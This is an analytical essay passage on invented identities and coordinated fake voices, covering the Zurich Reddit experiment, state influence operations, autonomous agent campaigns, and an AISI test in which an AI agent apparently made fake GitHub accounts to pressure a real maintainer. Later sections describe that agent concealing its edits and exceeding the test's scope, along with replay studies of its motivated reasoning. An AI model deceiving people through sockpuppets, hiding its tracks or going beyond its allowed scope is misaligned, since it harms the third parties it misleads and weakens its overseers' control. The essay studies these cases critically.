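Invented identities were common. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them, the writer claimed an identity, such as an ethnicity, a job or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, while only 4% claimed formal credentials. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors in the 100 identity labels they checked. Many of the claims were presumably mundane,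 such as working in tech, but they were still false, because a program has no career or ethnicity.

This second wrong also affected people who never read the comments. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) says the researchers failed the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated, among others. A real survivor who posts on the forum now has to persuade readers who have good reason to wonder whether the story is true.

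The third charge is that one team passed itself off as many members of the community. There is only weak evidence that its accounts staged agreement with one another, as the kettle site's three advisers did, or as fake citizens do in a political influence campaign. The system chose one reply per post, so the design did not call for several accounts to argue together against anyone. Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, so at most 17 threads contained more than one, and even there, one account could have replied twice.

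The released set may be missing about 250 comments, since The Decoder gives a total of 1,783. The draft also mentions only 1,061 posts, and if Jaidka and Ahmed's "threads" are not the same as posts, the accounts could overlap more than their figures suggest. But no one seems to have shown two of the accounts supporting each other in front of the same reader.

The accounts had no common message either. A direct reply on this forum must challenge the poster's view, so the accounts could argue for one side under one post and the opposite side under the next. The added persuasive effect of hearing several speakers agree is therefore unlikely to explain the deltas.

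The rest of the third charge concerns the forum as a whole. A regular reader might have seen the shelter worker, the survivor and the trauma counsellor in different discussions and taken them for three separate members. Using many accounts also helped the team avoid notice. A single account posting 10 to 15 times a day for four months would have looked stranger, and Reddit could have ended the experiment by banning it. If the team had told members that it ran all the accounts, they would have known that these were not separate people, but the survivor's story would still have been false.

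### Did the test need secrecy?

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary". People who know they are in an AI experiment may be more guarded than they would be with a real manipulator, who gives no warning. Earlier studies had often used paid participants in artificial settings. The team also said that members of this forum ask for counterarguments, that a person had checked every comment, and that the risk from covert AI persuasion was serious enough to justify breaking the rules.

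The point about measurement is a good one, but it does not settle the ethical question. Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, observe that researchers deceive people because they expect that people who knew the truth would behave differently. Deception therefore bypasses people's choice. Psychologists sometimes accept it if the benefits are large enough and participants learn the truth afterwards, while economists generally forbid it. Surveys cited in the paper found that people object more to explicit deception than to omission, which is a reason to judge the invented lives more harshly than the missing AI label.

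Deceiving participants is also different from enrolling people without their consent. In a typical psychology experiment, people agree to take part and learn the full purpose later. The forum's members never agreed to take part. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst describes taking part in research as a service, so people are entitled to hear about the risks, even low ones. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can justify deception, but that consent underpins respect for persons. She also said that researchers should involve the communities they study.

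The moderators say that they would have refused. A team that expects a refusal can't treat not asking as a technicality.

The harm also went beyond individuals. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Reading each comment for harmful content can't detect this damage, because it comes from people finding out that bots were posting.

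Even if the team had to keep the AI secret, that doesn't justify everything it did. The team could have tested hidden AI without inventing a rape survivor, which would also have improved the comparison with honest members. Nor did it need people's profiles for such a test, since the generic condition didn't require them.

The researchers could have studied the question in other ways, though each has limitations. The moderators point out that OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which involves no unwitting subjects but can't show how a poster would respond. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot could broaden the range of arguments in a debate even when openly labelled as AI, but they did not study persuasion.

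In the closest alternative, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Kalla recruited 3,160 participants and gave some of them a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by about 21 points.

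This shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion in people they have recruited. It doesn't replace the Zurich test, because the chatbot did not pretend to be a person and its users had not asked anyone to change their minds. A closer match would be a debate forum whose participants consent beforehand to debating members who may be AI and may lie about themselves. They would probably be more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, so the results might understate the danger, but that seems acceptable.

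### Who answered for the accounts

The researchers pointed to the ethics committee's approval, while the university said that the committee only gives advice and that the researchers were responsible. The committee had raised the right problems. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the project went to the committee in April 2024. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, but it had no power to stop the team. The moderators say that the team later switched from the values-based arguments in its application to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

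The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, the only publicly known penalty for an individual. It initially defended the project, telling the moderators that the insights were important and the risks minimal. It later announced an investigation and promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities before an experiment starts.

The researchers eventually offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data. Their names remain secret. According to The Atlantic, one of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, which is a good reason not to publish the names. The university knew whom to warn, so some accountability was still possible. Team members also approved each comment, which makes it hard to blame the model for the invented lives.

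Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit said it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. That fits the 21 early bans, but the remaining 13 accounts kept posting for months.

As of December 2026, neither the university's investigation nor Reddit's legal demands appear to have led to any published outcome.

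## Covert influence operations with invented journalists, experts and citizens

The Zurich accounts argued for whichever side suited the thread, whereas in a covert influence operation one party secretly uses many apparent people or organisations to push its own line. Some of these voices are AI text under an invented name. Others are real people who don't know who they are working for, so the audience would learn nothing about them from labels on the AI text.

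### What human campaigns left behind

People ran such campaigns by hand long before language models could write. In *An Army of Me* (2017), Kumar, Cheng and colleagues studied 3,656 sockpuppets in nine online discussion communities. The sockpuppets started fewer discussions than ordinary accounts, wrote shorter posts and used "I" more often. Some pairs with the same owner supported each other, but others didn't, and some owners made little effort to pass as two people.

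The researchers also trained a program to find sockpuppets. Given one sockpuppet and one ordinary account, it ranked the sockpuppet as more suspicious 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given a pair of accounts with the same owner and an unrelated pair, it picked the right pair 91% of the time. Common control is easier to detect by comparing accounts than by examining one alone. The study probably missed careful owners, though, because it identified accounts as sockpuppets only if they repeatedly posted from the same internet address in the same discussions within a short time.

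Governments have done this on a much larger scale. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, used leaked emails from a district propaganda office to estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Its employees write them while posing as ordinary citizens. Most of the posts praised the country, and they rarely argued with critics. They came in bursts when protest seemed likely, apparently to change the subject, which a campaign can do without changing anyone's opinion.

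In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), Schoch, Keller and colleagues analysed the campaigns that Twitter had exposed and published. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts posted or reposted the same message as another account in the campaign at about the same time. Ordinary users hardly ever did this. The campaign accounts' messages match because a manager sends instructions to hired workers who don't care about the cause and save effort by copying and pasting, often during the same shift.

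A single coincidence of timing is weak evidence that two accounts are coordinated, but repeated coincidences are much stronger evidence. If an ordinary account posts about a subject in one hour out of every 20, it has a 5% chance of being active in the same hour as another account's post, and about a 1 in 160,000 chance of matching four posts in a row. But 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, so around 300 pairs would match four times by chance. With eight posts, the expected number falls to 0.002.

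Unrelated people don't post independently of one another. A televised debate, for example, prompts thousands of them to post at once. Investigators therefore have to compare suspicious accounts with ordinary users who follow the same subject.

### Mia Clark and the seven bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the accounts of both.

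The company calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark". Its operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators appear to have controlled the center through an invented person named Mia Clark. They also used ChatGPT to discuss staff pay and hiring, according to 何's *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* (2026), which suggests that they were running the center themselves.

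The centre recruited real people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports, and OpenAI thinks they "conducted research tasks in good faith". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the centre published appeared to be their own original research, not AI text. A reader who asked whether AI had written a report could have received a truthful "no" without learning the important fact that a Russian group was paying for it. The centre had also lied to the researchers, who contributed their work and reputations without knowing this.

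Dark Clark mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. They also said that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Peru, posing as Lima's education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

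This came to light largely because the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the "Russian underlings" were trying to do less work, as many people do with AI, and that this helped get them caught. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Schoch and colleagues describe the same problem of lazy employees, but these employees were deceiving their managers as well as the public. Because of that deception, the story of the Peruvian email deserves some caution, although matching press reports are decent evidence for it.

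OpenAI calls the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven writers, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors. One was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly a freelance journalist. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper ran a column under that name, and that similar pieces appeared in Daily Kos, a progressive US site, and Middle East Monitor, a British one.

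The writers could support one another without mentioning each other. NBC News, which NPR cites, counted at least 21 articles by four of them in Middle East Monitor alone. A regular reader would have seen four commentators on the same war, all run by one operation. Each published article also added to the record its writer could show the next editor. OpenAI thinks a commercial firm was probably running the campaign for a client, but could not identify it.

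Some operations use the names of real experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI checked 36 articles published under expert profiles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere online. The institute misrepresented the experts as a group that supported it, which they had never agreed to do, even though the experts could be genuine and the articles sound.

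Invented people can also pose as an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fabricated Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged an influencer's content criticising the United States. They mainly misled the influencer, who would have seen what looked like public demand.

### Agents that run the accounts themselves

People did most of the work in both October cases. OpenAI said that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some steps easier. A few weeks earlier, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), in The New York Times, had reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had set hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, fill them with posts and coordinate their messages, with very little human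 involvement.

The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases the operators had turned off safeguards that might have blocked their requests. The story relies on unnamed US officials and on security researchers, who called the campaigns crude.

According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the story, Iran's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. Much less is known about the Chinese campaign. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, ran one of the Israeli campaigns. It used the Chinese model DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts and interact with posts about Israel's coming elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said this was a safety experiment on how people could abuse poorly protected models, and accepted that the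 company should have told the platforms. As in Zurich, the users who saw the posts had not agreed to take part.

Replacing employees with AI agents affects accountability. A government worker who posts as a citizen knows what he is doing and might leak internal emails, as someone did in China. Agents may also produce records, but no employee has to read them or decide whether to take part in the deception. The person who launched the agents still chose the goal and the deception, and so remains responsible for posts that no human approved.

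### Consensus made to order

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that such campaigns will become much more dangerous. The article, published in *Science* in January 2026, has 22 authors from fields including computer science and psychology. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to how people respond. A swarm also needs little supervision and can work across platforms.

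They fear that a swarm could manufacture what they call "synthetic consensus". Suppose its agents join a gardening group, a parents' forum and a football fan page, learn how people talk in each, and take part for months. Then a few agents in each group express the same doubt about the election commission, and others like their posts. Someone who belongs to two of the groups hears the doubt from people who seem to have nothing in common, and so takes it more seriously than if a single political page had repeated it. Real members may then pass it on in good faith, which makes the apparent agreement partly genuine.

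The same trick can work on AI systems. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. If this works, a reader who checks a rumour with a chatbot could get it back from what looks like another independent source.

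The mechanism is plausible, because people treat agreement as evidence and often fail to check whether sources are separate. But most of the article is a forecast, and it expects the harms to depend on whether platforms reward coordinated messages. The agent campaigns of 2026 show that some of the necessary tools now exist, but crude posts from new accounts are still far less sophisticated than a false persona that patiently takes part in a gardening group for months.

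### Reach and influence

OpenAI rates operations on the IO Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign's material spreads beyond where it began. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) calls these severity ratings, but they don't measure how many people believed the material.

| Campaign | Recorded reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Press stories in Peru and Poland, and a response from a member of the European Parliament | 5 |
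| Bogus Bylines, articles | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, social media comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

The 5 is the highest rating OpenAI has given to an operation it disrupted, and it seems largely due to one politician's reaction. The 2 million figure is also a rough upper limit, since most followers of an outlet never see a given article.

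The difference between the two halves of Bogus Bylines is more informative, because the same operators produced both. Seven invented names that got past editors reached further than batches of comments. OpenAI found the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. In a 2024 NPR story carried by LAist, OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helps operators produce content but doesn't help them get it in front of people in a credible way.

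This evidence counts against the idea that fake accounts are powerful simply because there are many of them, but it may be getting out of date. Iran's AI-run accounts reportedly had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026, so agents may be able to attract at least some of the audience that earlier operators struggled to find. It is unclear how many of those followers were real people or read much of what the accounts posted.

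An influence campaign can reach people without persuading them. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but doubts remain about whether they influence public opinion. The best measurement is of Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election, which people ran by hand. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, which found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the campaign's posts and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The laboratory experiments on multiple speakers don't contradict this, because their participants had to listen to every voice, whereas social media users can scroll past. In Kalla's eight-week test, a chatbot that quietly tried to persuade people also changed their views very little, even though it had far more of their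 attention than a stray tweet would.

These results make it unlikely that past campaigns changed many people's opinions, but campaigns could still have influence in other ways. A study of average opinion would not detect the effect of a campaign that changes the subject, as China's does, or one that persuades a few editors or politicians. Iran's agents tagged journalists and politicians, presumably to influence such people. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may even welcome exposure, because people who hear that many accounts are fake start to distrust the real ones.

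An unsuccessful campaign is still dishonest. The operators of Bogus Bylines deceived the editors who accepted Hoskins as a freelance writer, whether or not any readers changed their minds about the war.

### Finding one controller behind different voices

Older detection methods looked for accounts that behaved too much alike, and some campaigns can still be detected this way. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published in November 2026, describes more than 400 apparent sockpuppets that promoted the chipmaker Nvidia. After an embarrassing news story about its chief executive, six of them made the same point in nearly the same words. Another account had posted one reply three times in eight minutes.

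A language model removes the need to copy and paste because it can make one point in a hundred ways, with different slang and spelling mistakes, without extra work for anyone. The copying that Schoch and colleagues found came from workers saving effort, so there is no reason to expect as much of it when software writes the posts. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to use realistic pictures and vary their posting times, which would weaken the timing evidence too.

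But a controller can't vary the personas' conclusions, because the operation depends on their visible agreement. That agreement remains as a trace, along with the choice of whom to praise and whom to attack. Dozens of the pro-Nvidia accounts replied more than 100 times in all to one advocate of limits on chip exports. The network also supported one side in Sudan's civil war. Many people care about chip exports or Sudan, but few groups of strangers would take up both causes together.

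Agreement between accounts is weak evidence of common control by itself, because real campaigners agree too. If a trade union asks its members to post about a pay dispute on Monday morning, their posts will be coordinated. But each member still decides whether to post and could say something else, so the posts are not under common control. A detector that uses only the pattern of posts can't distinguish the union from a swarm that imitates one.

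Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the posts. OpenAI learned more about who ran the Social Research Center from the discussions of pay and the reports to superiors than it could have from the center's publications. It could see them because the operators used its service. Operators who download a model and run it on their own machines leave no such records with the developer, which may be the most worrying detail in the New York Times story. Platforms can still see how people create and log in to accounts, but they share little of this information with outsiders.

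A simple check can sometimes expose an invented journalist. In April 2026, an employee of the advocacy group Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter and would accept only written answers. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no trace of a Michael Chen linked to the site and concluded that the site was AI-generated. It also inferred from links to a political firm that a political group connected with OpenAI appeared to be funding the site. Editors could check a new contributor in similar ways, such as by making a video call or speaking to a previous employer. These checks would have helped much less against the Social Research Center, whose staff were real people and had done the work.

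Inferring who controls the accounts from who benefits is also risky. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company had only recently learned of the accounts that praised it and was trying to find their source. Model Republic traced them to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. A supporter, a contractor or someone hoping to embarrass the company could produce the same posts.

### What defenders can do

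Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. The monitoring would check whether accounts are authentic and independent, so nobody would have to rule on whether a post is true. This is sensible, but the union example shows why a flag should prompt an investigation rather than count as proof. Schroeder and colleagues recognise the danger of false positives, and want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

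They also suggest optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. The wording of the labels would matter a great deal. "Possibly AI-generated" would wrongly flag honest people who use AI to fix their English, and would miss the Social Research Center's human researchers. If the platform had good enough evidence, it could instead label an account as probably one of 40 with the same controller, so that readers would know not to count its opinion as independent.

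Schroeder and colleagues also propose denying advertising revenue to swarm content, leaving fake engagement out of rankings, and setting up a network of researchers to publish verified reports of incidents. The first two reduce the profit from manipulation even when nobody can name the operator. Their proposal for clearly labelled defensive agents that would post corrections is more doubtful. They themselves call it perhaps the most perilous countermeasure, since a government could use such agents against its critics. They also favour stronger checks on who is behind an account, but warn that millions of people lack identity documents and that dissidents need anonymity.

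Once an operation comes to light, publishers can take the simpler step of issuing a correction. It could list every article the outlet ran under the seven names and explain that one operation submitted them all, so that a reader who remembers four commentators on the war knows that all four came from one source. Middle East Monitor took down the fake writers' author pages, which protects new readers but doesn't inform earlier ones. The Hoskins posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR published its story, although the site's community rules forbid pretending to be someone else.

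## An AI model that made fake accounts, and developers' rules on honesty

In Bogus Bylines, people decided to invent seven writers. But in July 2026, an AI model invented several people without being asked and used them to pressure a real person.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity puzzle. Each agent worked by itself for many steps, looking for a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. One of the models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

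AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The change needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours on the attempt and calls its helper account a sockpuppet.

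Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations. Most of the recorded actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the nine runs were not nine campaigns with fake accounts.

One agent also posted public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same puzzle and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. Anyone following one of these accounts would have thought that one person wrote all its posts, when separate agents had written them. The number of names can therefore be lower than the number of speakers, as well as higher.

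### The XZ Utils precedent

Open-source programmers had seen a similar campaign before. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, revealed that someone had planted malicious code in XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2022, accounts with names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow, and urged him to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health. He gradually gave more control to a helpful contributor called Jia Tan, whose account later released the malicious versions.

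Nobody has publicly identified the people behind these names or proved that one party ran them all. Many investigators suspect that one party did, partly because the complainers left almost no other trace online. If they are right, the campaign needed few false statements, because development really was slow. The main falsehood was that several unconnected users had lost patience.

The XZ campaign took more than two years, while the AISI agent made its attempt in a day and a half. More importantly, somebody presumably chose to deceive Collin in the XZ case, though investigators haven't found out who. AISI could trace the fake identities to the agent through its records, but no human had decided to deceive the maintainer. The identities were still under common control, because one agent decided what they all said. If the maintainer had known this, they could have discounted the apparent support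 without learning who had started the agent.

### Replaying the incident

The agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. It called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were invented too. If it believed this, its fake accounts would be closer to moves in a game than to lies.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary to make room to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They also inserted up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue from this edited summary in a simulation, 25 times for each number of details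 tried. They also asked it directly whether continuing would harm anyone.

With about four added details, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 details. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs, when it should not have attacked at all. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

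Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite answering, when asked, that this would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models, all Claude, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 often answered a direct question correctly and then acted against its answer. This matters for any rule that relies on asking, because a model that would admit to being an AI when asked might still run five fake reviewers when nobody asks.

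The replays have limits as evidence about fake accounts. They began with the attack already under way, and they counted any continued attack or preparation for one, whether or not it involved an invented person. A second test used 100 simulated scenarios and recorded several stages, including creating a fake identity. Claude Opus 4.8 did that in 27% of runs and influenced a human reviewer in 6%, although it often ran out of room before a run ended. Mythos 5 carried the attack through to the final stage in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that Astra also created fake identities, so the problem isn't confined to one company. (Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its surroundings were fabricated.)

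Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use one. In 34%, it argued circularly that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was artificial.

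The researchers call this motivated reasoning because every bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the model finish its task. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, since they drew up the list from errors they had already noticed. The comparison between models is better evidence. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

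Newer Claude models behaved much better, and Opus 5.5 never attacked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be more honest, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested. In the second test, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. AISI's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

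### Responsibility without a puppeteer

The Record reports that incidents like this have raised questions about liability. When an agent invents people, its tester, developer or deployer could be responsible. AISI was the tester and, in practice, the deployer, since it chose the task and the agent's access to the outside world.

AISI accepted much of this. It said its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had not built monitoring to watch the test as it ran. Nobody had told the agent to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the agent think it couldn't solve the puzzle without going out of scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same with the correct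 instructions.

Anthropic's emphasis seems to have shifted from testing to the model's conduct. In August, the company said that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, it was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported.

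Both descriptions seem right, because the tester and the developer controlled different things. AISI could have blocked the agent's access to GitHub, while only Anthropic could change how the model was trained. Neither lied to the maintainer, but both were at fault for failing to prevent a lie, which is a different fault from that of the operators of Bogus Bylines. Anyone who gives a persistent agent a hard task and open internet access should guard against deception, even if they don't intend any. Blaming only "Mythos 5" would make it another scapegoat identity.

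AISI did take on the practical duties that come with control. It told GitHub about the activity, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. The maintainer therefore learned what had happened, whereas many readers of the seven invented journalists did not.

A commercial deployer would have less excuse than a laboratory studying what models can do. If a software company's agent invented satisfied users to get its code accepted, the company would have chosen the task and would also stand to gain. Agents have also put pressure on people outside tests. Anthropic describes a case in which the maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It used only one persona, so the attack did not appear to come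 from several critics.

### What the developers' rules ask

Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave in a document it calls a constitution, first published in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including by creating false impressions with technically true statements. Claude should also not deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for, and the maintainer was such a third party.

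The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions. If a user asks Claude to play a pirate, Claude isn't lying when it talks about its ship. An operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) can give it another name and personality. But Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. If a user asks Claude to play a human detective and then, in character, asks the detective whether he is human, the question isn't sincere.

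The constitution addresses the kind of reasoning that AISI found. When Claude meets an obstacle in a long task, it is supposed to guard against motivated reasoning and be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a related line, that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". In the July incident, the model therefore broke rules that already covered its behavior, and a more detailed document might not have prevented this.

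In the 2025 editions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI told the model not to mislead users, whether by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The model could play an assigned persona only as far as it could do so honestly, which seems to require it to admit to being an AI when a user sincerely wants to know. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including "honesty and transparency", and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

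Both companies' rules also cover agents that direct other agents. Under the constitution, Claude should treat agents it directs roughly as an operator or user treats Claude. It should brief them properly and deal with them in good faith while staying alert to bad conduct. A good test of a message to these agents is whether the humans in charge would approve of it if they fully understood it. The 2025 Model Spec treated output from other agents as information with no authority of its own. These rules protect the people in charge of a team of agents, but they don't cover what the team owes to an outsider who hears its members as separate voices.

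The constitution has no specific rule for one model speaking as several characters to the same audience. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec had none either, and none of the five values in the October revision deals specifically with it. The general rules on honesty cover the agent in the AISI test, because it knew it was behind every account. They work less well for the kettle site, where the separate prompts may give the model no information about the engineer when it plays the cook. The model can then truthfully admit to being an AI and still help mislead the shopper.

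A rule for models could cover the first case by forbidding them to use several identities with people who would take them for separate parties, or to deny common control when someone sincerely asks. The second case needs a rule for operators, who can see the whole arrangement. A developer could require any business that shows customers several characters to tell the model playing each character about the others, and to tell customers who runs them.

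### "It was only a role"

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an actor or author. By learning to predict text written by and about many people, the model learns to simulate many characters. Further training then refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users meet. On this view, Claude is itself a character, and the fake reviewers could look like a few more, which might seem to excuse creating them.

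Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and describe two opposing views of what lies behind the Assistant. On one view, the model has its own agency and plays the Assistant for reasons we can't see. On the other, the model is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. They think it makes sense to talk about a character's beliefs and goals, even if it is risky to attribute these to the underlying model.

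This dispute matters for predicting what a model will do, but the fake accounts misled the maintainer whichever side is right. If the model is like an operating system, the Assistant invented the reviewers much as a person might open five email accounts. If something else is playing the Assistant, there is one more layer of pretence. A novelist can write a begging letter from an imaginary orphan, but would commit fraud by mailing it to a real person as a genuine appeal.

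A better defence is that the agent took the maintainer for a fellow character. An actor who frightens a passer-by because he thinks she is an extra does something less bad than an actor who deliberately frightens a stranger. But we would ask whether he had good reason to think so. Mythos 5's reasons were poor, and in the replays it often attacked in situations where it would say, if asked, that the maintainer was real. The defence may reduce the blame for the original incident, but it doesn't make the fake accounts acceptable.

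Marks and colleagues also discuss a training result that helps show when the excuse is valid. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, apparently because a malicious or careless character would write such code. The effect largely disappears if the training prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, since a well-meaning character might write it on request. Similarly, a model that plays four labelled panellists for a user who wants to hear several sides is doing what the user asked.

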